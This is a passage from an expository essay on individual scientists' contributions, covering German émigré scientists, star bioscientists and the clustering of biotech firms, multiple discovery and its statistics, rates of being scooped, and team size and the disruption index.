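| Co-authors | 13–16.5% less output | New collaborations abroad |
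| German departments | Lasting decline | The émigrés and would-be recruits worked elsewhere |
| American chemical fields | 31% more patents | Inventors may have left other fields |

The results for departments and professorships are mostly about who does the work and where. They matter a great deal to a university or a country, but they would look much the same whether science as a whole had lost a lot or nothing.

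The co-authors' losses and the students' lower lifetime citations come closer to measuring a change in total knowledge. In both cases people who were still doing mathematics, physics or chemistry seem to have done less or worse work, and it is hard to see who would have gained by the same amount. German journals had just lost many of their best contributors, so a shortage of space is unlikely to explain the decline. The American patents probably reflect some real addition to knowledge, because the number of patents isn't fixed the way a journal's pages are, but nobody knows how many of them replaced other inventions.

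Any total would have to include the work the dismissed scientists went on to do. The most famous usually found new posts quickly, while older and less well-known people often struggled. Most of the few who never left Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves, and whatever they would have discovered was lost to science everywhere. John von Neumann, the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's data, counts as a loss to Germany, but he did much of his most important work in the United States.

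## Did star bioscientists decide where biotechnology firms were founded?

The rise in patents in the German émigrés' fields suggests that leading scientists can affect industry as well as research. Economists have studied this most closely in American biotechnology, an industry that grew out of one laboratory technique. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues published a way to put foreign DNA into bacteria. Bacteria that carry the gene for a human protein can make that protein, so a company could produce medicines such as insulin by growing bacteria in a tank.

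Commercialization followed quickly, according to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*. Cohen and Boyer applied for patents on the method at the urging of Stanford's licensing director. In 1976 Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech, and Biogen followed two years later. Anyone could read the 1973 paper, but at first few people could make the technique work, and newcomers mostly had to learn it by working beside someone who already knew it.

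### The 327 stars

In 1988 the sociologist Lynne Zucker and the psychologist Marilynn Brewer began a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, of elite bioscientists and new firms. The economist Michael Darby joined them in 1992. The team identified star scientists from GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) defines a star as someone who by 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them. Worldwide, 327 people qualified. The team collected all the stars' sequence articles by hand and recorded where each author worked.

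The rule leaves out anyone whose brilliant work was in another part of biology. Zucker and Darby accept this because genetic engineering dominated the commercial uses of biotechnology.

*Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996) reports that the stars were 0.8% of the scientists in GenBank and appeared on 17.3% of the articles. An Ohio State University press release, *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows* (1998), adds that they published almost 22 times as many articles as the average scientist in their field. That number appears to be 17.3 divided by 0.8. If so, it is too high, because an article with four authors counts once in the total but adds one to each author's record. If a typical article had four authors, the average scientist would have four times as many articles as that calculation implies, and the stars would have published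 about five times as many as the average scientist, or somewhat more if stars often wrote together.

### Regions with stars and regions without

Zucker, Darby and Brewer published their main result in the *American Economic Review* in 1998. They identified 751 American firms that worked in biotechnology in 1990, of which 511 were new companies, 150 were new units of existing companies, and 90 were hard to classify. The firms clustered around the universities and institutes where the stars had worked ten years earlier, especially near San Francisco and Boston.

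Those areas also had famous universities and a lot of federal research money, so the clustering alone doesn't show that the stars mattered. To separate such influences, researchers usually fit an equation of this form:

$$\ln E[F] = a + bS + cU + dG + eV$$

F is the number of new firms in a region, S the number of active stars, U a measure of its universities, G its federal research money, and V the number of local venture capital firms. If b were 0.1 (an invented value), then among regions with the same universities, grants and investors, each additional star would multiply the expected number of new firms by about 1.1, and ten additional stars would multiply it by about 2.7.

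Universities and federal money both mattered, but star scientists had an effect beyond them. Local venture capital was unrelated to the number of firms once the equation included the other factors. Brewer concluded that the companies went to the scientists "rather than the other way around".

The venture capital result shows, at most, that a region didn't need many investors of its own. Financing a firm in another city is easier than moving a laboratory there, and a venture capitalist co-founded Genentech. Investors may also have opened offices near the stars, which would make it hard to separate their effects statistically.

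### Natural excludability

Economists often assume that any number of people can use a discovery at the same time, and that it is hard to stop them. On this view, where the discoverers are shouldn't matter much to an industry, because a firm anywhere could read the paper and start work.

Zucker and Darby argue that new biotechnology was different because much of the knowledge was tacit, meaning that its holders could do things they couldn't fully write down. Outsiders had to learn it by working with the discoverers, or with people who had already done so. Zucker and Darby call this **natural excludability**. The knowledge is hard to copy without its holder, which excludes competitors even without the legal protection of a patent. It is also scarce because a scientist working at one firm's laboratory bench can't work at another's at the same time.

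Zucker and Darby found in interviews that stars knew very well what their discoveries were worth, and either founded firms or traded with existing ones. This is evidence against a competing explanation for the clusters, that stars give their knowledge away in seminars or over drinks and nearby firms hear it first.

Zucker and Darby used Californian firms to test the two explanations. Firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, as expected if ideas spread locally. But when Zucker and Darby separated out the "linked" stars, who had written articles with a firm's own scientists, they found that the whole benefit of being nearby came from the firms with linked articles. *Intellectual Capital and the Firm*, a working version of this analysis, found that linked stars had a strong positive effect on products in development, products on the market and employment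 growth.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate. In Zucker and Darby's *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, the increase in collaboration associated with one more product on the market is also associated with 1,550 more employees. Few biotechnology firms of the time employed that many people, so a handful of unusually large companies may account for much of the estimate. Zucker and Darby also point out that nine of the ten most successful new firms, by market value in the late 1990s, had linked articles by 1985. The fact that the articles came first strengthens the evidence, but the figure means little unless we know how many of the less successful firms had such articles too.

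If this account is right, "spillover" is a slightly misleading word for the stars' help to industry, because it usually suggests a benefit that nobody pays for. These scientists often got shares, salaries or research money in return. Their help still belongs in S in the formula for counterfactual contribution, because the firms would have achieved less without it.

### Founders who went elsewhere

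A firm can work with a star scientist who lives in another region. Engel and Heneric, in *Do University Based Regions Really Attract Outside Entrepreneurs*, cite a 1996 study by David Audretsch and Paula Stephan, in which 42% of university-based founders held a stake in a biotechnology firm outside their own region. Most founders therefore stayed close to home, but a large minority evidently could contribute from a distance or were willing to move.

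Engel and Heneric also point out that professors may start firms in their home towns because their families and friends are there. Regions with many stars would then have many firms even if no knowledge passed from the stars to anyone else. People who come from outside to found a firm are therefore better evidence that a region's knowledge attracts business.

One study covered 1,886 founders of 874 German biotechnology firms that started between 1995 and 2003. About 61% of the founders were local people with a doctorate, roughly a fifth were scientists from other regions, and the rest had no doctorate. Counties with more research had more founders with doctorates, both local and from elsewhere. The amount of research in a county didn't explain where founders without doctorates set up their firms.

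This fits natural excludability fairly well, because only people with research training seem to have gained from being near the research. It also suggests that the American clusters didn't form just because professors stayed where they already lived. But the German study measured the general stock of knowledge in a county rather than the presence of stars, and scientists may move to a university town for its jobs and laboratories as well as its ideas.

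### The same kind of star under different rules

Japan provides a useful comparison because it had stars but different laws. Until the late 1990s, financial regulations there prevented the venture capital and stock-market listings that paid for many American start-ups. Professors at national universities couldn't start firms on the side, although they could generally patent discoveries in their own names. Zucker and Darby report how the results differed:

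| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that took up biotechnology | Many new ones | Almost all existing ones |
| Usual place of joint work | Often the firm's laboratory | The university's laboratory |
| Effect of stars on where firms entered | Strong | Significantly weaker |
| Effect of joint work on a firm's success | Strong | About as strong |

In the last two rows, working with a star seems to have helped Japanese firms about as much as American ones, but Japanese firms didn't need to be nearby because they could send employees to the professor's laboratory for a time. Japan's existing economic geography had more influence on which regions took up biotechnology. So the stars' knowledge may have been valuable in both countries, but how strongly it drew firms to a particular city depended on rules about who could own a company and where the work took place.

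Europe had a substantial share of the world's star bioscientists but fewer than 10% of the stars who had published with a firm or as its employee. Countries where more of the stars worked at research institutes instead of universities tended to have fewer stars with firm ties. Zucker and Darby suspect that the institutes' rules kept their scientists away from business. The comparison covers so few countries that it is only suggestive, but it shows that a region could have excellent bioscientists and still get little industry from them.

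### Which came first?

Star scientists chose where to work, so their locations were not random. An ambitious biologist in the 1970s might have chosen San Francisco because she expected an industry to grow there, or because the local university let professors run companies. Universities differed in these rules, which could have attracted both stars and firms. Comparing scientists' locations in 1980 with firms in 1990 rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which stars followed existing companies, but it can't rule out a common cause.

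The definition of a star is also a problem, because the team chose its stars by what they had published up to 1990, when all 751 firms already existed. If working with a firm makes a scientist more productive, some scientists may have qualified as stars partly because they had firms nearby.

Zucker and Darby's own results suggest that ties with firms may have helped stars do more research. Stars who had worked for firms and held patents received about nine times as many citations a year to their sequence articles as stars who had done neither, though this could be because firms chose the best scientists. Zucker and Darby also followed the same scientists over time and found that American stars published more, and got more citations per article, during their ties with firms than before or after. They conclude that stars used some of the money from these ties to advance their own research.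 Comparing scientists with themselves rules out lasting differences in ability as the explanation, but not timing, since a firm is most likely to approach a scientist when her work is going unusually well.

Zucker, Darby and Maximo Torero also looked at when academic stars first published with a firm. This was more likely for stars who had more citations or more firms nearby. It seems that stars helped bring firms to a region, and firms then drew more of the stars into business. The United States and Japan had the most stars with firm ties and were attracting stars from the rest of the world.

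Another possibility is that firms attract other firms. In sociologists' theory of population ecology, the first few companies make a new kind of business look respectable, which encourages more people to start one until competition makes starting one unattractive again. *Fundamentals or Population Dynamics and the Geographic Distribution of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* compares this account with one based on resources such as skilled scientists. It finds that resources predict where and when firms appeared, whereas ecological models describe the totals well but predict location poorly.

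A cleaner test would follow stars who moved for reasons unrelated to local industry and see whether firms appeared in the new place and stopped appearing in the old one. The closest example is the German chemists who fled to America, but Moser and colleagues compared fields of chemistry, not cities. Their study therefore supports the claim that stars can stimulate invention but doesn't show that stars decide where it happens.

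### Did investors pay for the knowledge or the name?

A young biotechnology firm may go for years without a product, and most investors can't judge its science. For them, a famous scientist's involvement is a signal that someone who can judge the science thinks the firm is worth her time. As a signal, she could raise the firm's value without teaching its staff anything.

In *Going Public When You Can in Biotechnology*, Darby and Zucker studied nearly all the American biotechnology firms founded up to 1989 that had not yet listed on the stock market. In any given year, a firm was more likely to list if stars had written more articles with its employees or as its employees, if it used recombinant DNA, or if it held more patents. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong report in *Commercializing Knowledge* that firms with such ties to stars also listed earlier and raised more money.

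These findings fit both explanations, because investors should pay more for a firm whether its science is better or only looks better. The results for products give some support to the explanation that stars contributed real knowledge. A joint article usually means that the star worked with the firm's scientists, and firms with joint articles had more products as well as more money. But money also pays for product development, so a star whose name raised $50 million could increase the number of products without doing any research at the firm.

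One could separate the effect of a star's research from the effect of the star's name by comparing stars who did research with a firm and equally famous scientists who only sat on its advisory board. If both groups helped equally, the benefit probably came from the name. The effect of a name should also shrink once a firm has products that investors can judge, just as a Howard Hughes appointment did little for papers that readers had already had a year or more to assess.

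### How long the advantage lasted

Zucker and Darby estimate that the stars' knowledge had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973, until about 1983 to 1988. They attribute that value to the combination of a technique that few people knew and the genius to apply it in new ways. The technique spread until students could learn it in any reputable graduate programme, and knowing it eventually earned no more than a normal return on the cost of learning it.

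A period of this length is plausible for a skill that people teach in person. If ten people know a technique and everyone who knows it trains one new person a year, the number doubles annually and passes 10,000 after ten years. If everyone trains one person every two years, it takes about 17 years. The stars slowed the spread in a similar way, because when they expected a discovery to be especially valuable, they tended to work only with people from their own organisation, and fewer outsiders learned the methods. Some of their value in these years therefore came from keeping others out, which was good for the stars and their firms but not for science.

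In the formula for counterfactual contribution, R (the part that others would have produced anyway) starts small in such a period because hardly anyone else can do the work. R grows as more people learn the technique, so a scientist who is just as able in 1990 as in 1975 can have a smaller counterfactual contribution. The German founders show that the location of research still mattered in the late 1990s, when gene splicing was routine. This may be because few people had learned some of the newer techniques, or because regions with a lot of research attract firms for reasons that have little to do with scarcity.

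Counting sequences also stopped being a good way to find stars once improved sequencing machines let one scientist report far more sequences than anyone could have found by hand. Zucker and Darby ended their count in 1990, before this happened.

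## Would someone else have made the same discovery soon after?

The formula for counterfactual contribution subtracts R, the results that others would have produced anyway. R was small in the early years of biotechnology, when few people could do the work, but it may usually be large. Two or more people have often reached the same result independently. Sociologists call this multiple discovery, and each case a "multiple". If most discoveries happen this way, losing even a brilliant scientist should do little more than delay discoveries.

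### Ripe for discovery

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made this case in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) by listing 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made at about the same time. According to the writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

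Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish, for example, kept many of his results to himself, and other people rediscovered them after his death. On Merton's view, discoveries that only one person ever made need a special explanation.

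Merton thought that most discoveries made by only one scientist would have been made by others if the first had not published. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of his arguments was that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about priority if nobody else were close. But scientists may overestimate how close their rivals are. For *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) surveyed 822 structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The biologists estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted their own paper, but the actual figure was about 3%.

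Merton thought geniuses mattered even though other people would eventually have made each of their discoveries, because it would have taken many people to make them all. If a scientist makes 30 discoveries, and a different colleague would otherwise have made each one, she has done the work of 30 people even though no single discovery depended on her. His evidence was that undisputed geniuses had been involved in a great many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person.

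Merton also pointed out that a list of multiples leaves out everyone who tried to solve a problem and failed. If three out of four people solved it, a solution was almost certain, but if three out of 3,000 did, each had about one chance in 1,000. With only 300 people working on it, there would then be a 74% chance that nobody succeeded. He therefore warned funders that cutting "wasteful duplication" could make an inevitable discovery unlikely.

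### The same discovery, made independently?

The inventions grouped together on these lists are often less alike than their shared names suggest. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives several examples. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Other cases weren't independent. Thomas Hancock began developing his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

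Natural selection is one of the closest matches between independent discoveries. Charles Darwin had worked out the theory by about 1840 but still hadn't published it in 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing essentially the same idea. Wallace couldn't have copied the theory, since it was still private, but the two men had some sources in common. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population, and Wallace had read Darwin's account of his voyage on the *Beagle*.

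Without Darwin, natural selection would have become public at about the same time, but biologists might have taken longer to accept it. The papers by Darwin and Wallace presented to the Linnean Society in 1858 attracted little notice, while Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published the next year with two decades of evidence behind it, attracted a great deal. Patrick Matthew had described natural selection in 1831, in a book about growing timber for ships, and hardly anyone noticed. Merton pointed out that a discovery can fail to enter science the first time someone makes it, so later discoverers aren't necessarily superfluous.

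General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a more contested case. Hilbert presented his version in Göttingen on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin. Historians still argue about whether Hilbert had the correct equations by then, because the surviving printer's proofs of his paper don't contain them in their final form and part of a page is missing. Either way, Hilbert wasn't working independently, since Einstein had lectured on the unfinished theory in Göttingen that summer and the two exchanged letters in November.

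Whether someone else would soon have discovered general relativity depends on when we imagine Einstein dying. If he had died just after his Göttingen lectures, Hilbert might well have finished the theory within months. If Einstein had died in 1906, before he started on the problem, Hilbert would have had no lectures to build on, and nobody knows how long the right theory would have taken. Other physicists were trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, but the best-known rival theory, by Gunnar Nordström, wrongly implied that the sun doesn't bend starlight.

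### What chance alone would produce

Even a long list of genuine multiples wouldn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times improving or limiting the odds. In the simplest model of this kind, many people might make a given discovery, each has a small chance, and their attempts are independent. The number of people who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution:

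$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make the discovery, and μ is the average number who do. If μ is 1, the probability that nobody makes it is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The probability that exactly one person does is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. So 63% of the possible discoveries are made, and 26.4/63.2, or 42%, of those are multiples.

| Average number of successes (μ) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
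|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If μ were 1, historians would find many multiples, but scientists would still have missed more than a third of the discoveries they could have made, and those wouldn't appear on anyone's list.

In the model, 37 of 100 possible discoveries have one discoverer and 26 have several. Scientists make these discoveries 100 times in total, and in 37 of those cases nobody else makes the same one, so a scientist who makes a discovery has a 37% chance of being its only discoverer. But 58% of the discoveries that are made have only one discoverer. The figures differ because a discovery with three discoverers counts three times when we count people and once when we count discoveries.

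The weakest assumption is that μ is the same for every discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, using the disruption index to find papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later reference lists. The number of discoverers per discovery had a long tail, which doesn't fit Merton's Poisson model. We would expect a long tail if some problems attract far more people than others.

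Suppose μ, the expected number of times a discovery is made independently, is 0.1 for half of all possible discoveries and 1.9 for the other half, so the average is still 1. Then 53% of possible discoveries are never made, compared with 37% when μ is 1 for all of them. But 60% of the discoveries that are made are multiples, meaning they are made independently more than once, compared with 42% when μ is 1 for all. Uneven attention therefore makes discoveries look more inevitable, even though more of them are never made.

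Li and colleagues see their results as support for Merton's view that historical context matters more than individual genius. However, two papers can displace the same older work without reporting the same finding. For example, each might offer a different replacement for an old method.

### How often do scientists get beaten to a result?

Structural biology has unusually good data on this question. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it, and the archive keeps the structure secret until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results, including teams that never published. They counted two teams as racing if the second deposited its structure before the first team's became public.

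One study found 1,611 races between teams working on the same structure from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all structures. In one, a team in Irvine, California, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein a week before a team in Leiden did. The Leiden team wrote that the two arrangements were "essentially identical". Irvine's structure became public two months before Leiden's, so without the Irvine team, the discovery would have been delayed by about two months.

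The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', or about 44% of the pair's total, so the losers still received substantial credit. Credit also depended on a laboratory's reputation, an example of Merton's Matthew effect. Well-known laboratories got 65% of the citations when they beat little-known ones, but little-known laboratories got only 46% when they beat well-known ones.

The 5% figure leaves out teams that were still working when a rival published, so it understates how many structures somebody else would soon have solved. But Hill and Stein counted proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50% similar, so some pairs weren't exact duplicates.

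Other evidence suggests that close races are rare for ordinary papers. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists. Of these, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. The 63% and 2.5% figures are compatible, since someone who does 40 projects with a 2.5% risk each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

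The management scholar Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins" in biomedicine, pairs of papers that later articles repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. Howard Temin and David Baltimore each reported one such discovery, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in the same issue of *Nature* in 1970, and it won a Nobel Prize in 1975. Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others. Fewer than one paper in 1,000 belongs to a pair, but this is a poor estimate of how common multiple discoveries are, because the method only detects papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full text.

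The figure for patents is even lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 decisions from these proceedings between 1998 and 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%.

Potter got a very different result for famous inventions. He studied about 190 from a list of historically important inventions between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them (55%), he found that more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and for 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and argues that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from accidents. Even an invention that depended on an accident can have more than one inventor.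 The point-contact transistor owed a lot to Brattain's failed oxide layer, yet Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built a very similar device near Paris in 1948, apparently without knowing about the one at Bell Labs.

### Problems that everyone could see

The gap between 3% and 38% arises partly because Potter counted near-successes and attempts made years apart, while Hill and Stein counted only projects finished within months of each other. It also reflects the choice of problems. Hill and Stein show in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. Structures involved in races received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. According to Clancy, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

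A race can only happen when at least two teams have noticed the same problem. Data on races therefore make scientists look more replaceable than they are, because they leave out work on questions that nobody else had thought to ask. Including structures without races doesn't remove this bias, because structural biologists mostly study proteins that others already know about, using the same method, and each problem has one right answer. Someone who invents a new field has no list of known problems to work from.

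Clancy concludes that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people are looking for them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else tries. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and multiples are still common across the list. He admits this is weak evidence because he didn't separate these inventions from those whose value was obvious in advance. His list also can't include important inventions that everyone has missed.

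If the timing of discoveries depended only on whether a field was ready for them, groups of scientists cut off from each other should keep finding the same things. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85% and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar each year. Titles show what people worked on rather than what they found, and the war may have changed their interests. But Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during their long separation.

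### How long would the wait have been?

It is more useful to estimate how long a discovery would have been delayed than to say only that someone else would have made it, since the delay could be a month or a century. Suppose other people would reach a result at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average delay is 1/λ. At a rate of 0.2 per year, removing the discoverer delays the result by five years on average. The chance that nobody has found it after five years is 37%, the same as in the Poisson model with μ equal to 1, because a rate of 0.2 over five years gives an average of one success.

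| Rate at which others would find it | Average delay | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 5 years | 2% |
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 14% |
| 0.025 a year | 40 years | 61% |

The last row is close to Clancy's estimate for an ordinary paper. He considers a project that takes a year, with a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes the result first. If the scientist drops the project and that chance stays the same each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes the result within 20 years. For important problems, he suggests the rate might be about 10% a year.

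These rates are unlikely to stay constant. Nobody could have flown a powered aeroplane before there was a light enough engine, so for most of history the rate was zero. Potter recently used the AI model Claude to estimate when a wide range of inventions first became possible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier than they did. Engines were good enough for flight by the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came long after they became possible. These dates depend on Claude's judgement of what earlier inventors could have done, but the stethoscope is a convincing example, since the first one was little more than a tube.

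Removing a scientist can also change how quickly others make the discovery. They might get there sooner if she had been keeping them out of the field, as suggested by the newcomers who enter a field after a star scientist dies. Or they might slow down without a rival. Teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their results two months faster than teams working on less important proteins, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*.

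### When a few years matter

A delay matters if people would have used the result in the meantime. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, getting it five years later means 50,000 more deaths, even if its discovery was inevitable. Before anaesthesia, each year of delay meant another year of surgery on patients who were awake. In a war, a few months can decide the outcome, as the scientists at Los Alamos knew. By contrast, Greek mathematicians studied the ellipse about 1,800 years before Kepler used it to describe the orbits of planets, so a five-year delay in their work would have made no difference to him.

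How important a discovery looks also depends on the period we consider. With a rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, the world would on average lack the result for 3.2 of the first five years, but for only about five of the first fifty. Over a long enough period, almost any replaceable discovery looks unimportant unless other work had to wait for it.

That exception is important for scientists who make many discoveries. Suppose a scientist makes five unrelated discoveries, each of which others would have made five years later on average. Now suppose instead that each discovery depends on the one before, and that she makes all five in quick succession. Others can't start on the second until somebody has made the first, so without her the fifth would come about 25 years late, even though others would still need only five years on average for each step. The people who replace her would also have to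 put aside other work, which then gets done later or not at all.

Einstein developed his theory of gravity in steps that built on each other. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, and by 1912 he was treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. He needed both ideas before he could look for the equations that Hilbert also pursued in 1915. Hilbert's work shows that someone else could have taken the last step once Einstein had taken the others, but it is very weak evidence of how long the whole sequence would have taken without Einstein.

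## Do breakthroughs come from individuals or from teams?

Einstein published the final equations of general relativity alone. A century later, the paper reporting the first detection of gravitational waves, which his theory predicts, had about 1,000 authors. If breakthroughs now come from teams, it is harder to tell what any one person contributed, and a brilliant scientist's colleagues may limit what she can achieve.

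### The growth of teams

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million American patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. The cost of equipment can't explain all of this increase, because teams also became more common in fields that need very little equipment. In mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% over the same period.

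Team papers also got more citations. In science and engineering, they averaged 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Leaving out self-citations reduced this average lead by only 5 to 10%. Solo papers were once more likely than team papers to become extremely highly cited, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

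Teams also use more people, so a four-author paper with 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper has about half as many citations per author. This comparison is a little unfair to teams, since each author probably spends less time on a joint paper than on a solo one. At 1,000 citations, teams lead by enough that they are still ahead per author.

Jones attributes the growth of teams to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, a newcomer has to learn more before she can add anything, so she either studies for longer or masters a smaller part of the field. In 2009 he reported that American inventors were getting their first patents later in life and becoming more specialised. If he is right, even a genius needs collaborators, unless she learns fast enough to master several specialties herself. Some of the growth may also come from scientists listing helpers as authors when they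 would once have thanked them in a footnote.

The trend has continued. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers that had at least five references and one citation. Their counts give these shares:

| Authors | 1950s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 13% |
| Two to four | 49% | 50% |
| Five or more | 2% | 37% |

Small teams kept their share of papers, while large teams gained share from solo authors. But people still write many papers alone. The data include 129,000 solo papers from the 1950s and about 3 million from the 2010s, though better records probably explain some of the increase.

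### Do small teams have the new ideas?

A paper can collect many citations without containing a new idea. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) therefore compared teams by the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Disruption fell as teams grew in all three datasets: 42 million papers from 1954 to 2014, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects.

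They illustrate the index with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of how systems such as sandpiles organise themselves, and it scores 0.86 because later authors mostly cite it alone. The other reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted in the 1920s, and it scores −0.58 because later authors almost always cite the old predictions alongside it. That work won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper was unimportant.

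Of solo-authored papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, which is 72% more than if team size made no difference. For papers with ten authors, the share was 1.4%. The pattern held in most fields, but engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions.

When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person, those with more coauthors still scored lower, so the difference isn't only due to more original people preferring small teams. Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to attract attention. Wu and colleagues conclude that small teams start new lines of research, large teams develop them, and science needs both.

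### A large effect or an artefact?

How much disruption falls as teams grow depends on whether it is measured in percentiles or raw scores. It falls by 70 percentile points between one author and 50, but percentiles exaggerate small differences in this index. In the same data, review articles and the articles they review are 31 percentile points apart, although their average scores differ by only 0.0017. Petersen and colleagues used the raw score and found that team size made very little difference, and that disruption began to rise with team size from eight authors upwards.

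For patents, whether disruption rises or falls with team size depends on whose citations are counted. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an early version of the study, reports that disruption falls with team size when measured by applicants' citations but rises when measured by examiners' citations. The 2019 version reasonably uses only applicants' citations, because examiners list the inventions a patent competes with rather than those it built on.

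Larger teams also write longer reference lists, which lower the disruption index however original the paper is. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths as solo authors, the index rose with team size.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original finding against Petersen and colleagues. They controlled statistically for the length of reference lists and found that large teams look more disruptive over five years of citations but less disruptive over ten or more. They attribute this to the slow recognition of small teams' work. Huang and Xie deleted references instead, and found that disruption rose with team size over every period from 2 to 30 years. The two methods therefore give conflicting results over ten years or more, and deletion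 is also an imperfect test because it changes which earlier works count as a paper's foundations.

Huang and Xie also propose a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also scores a random Nobel-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

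But a paper can score higher on the new index simply because it has more citations. If a new paper cites a reference that has 200 citations, and a tenth of the works citing the new paper also cite that reference, the new paper scores 0.07 with 20 citations and 0.73 with 1,000. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both have many citations, so they would score well even if they were no more disruptive than other papers. The evidence does not yet show that either small or large teams produce more original work.

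Evidence from Nobel Prizes is inconclusive. Wu and colleagues found that Nobel-winning papers came disproportionately from small, disruptive teams, while Huang and Xie report an average of 6.45 authors for winning papers and 2.22 for comparable ordinary ones. But a single very large team can raise an average considerably. One paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the mean for the 468 Nobel papers in Huang and Xie's main sample.

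### Separating one coauthor from another

A joint paper doesn't show how much each author contributed, but the authors' papers with other people can help. Suppose that coauthors' contributions simply add up. Ann and Ben's papers average 30 citations, Ann and Carla's 26, and Ben and Carla's 16. The only values that fit all three averages are 20 for Ann, 10 for Ben and 6 for Carla. If Ann and Ben had only ever published with each other, we would know only that their contributions add up to 30.

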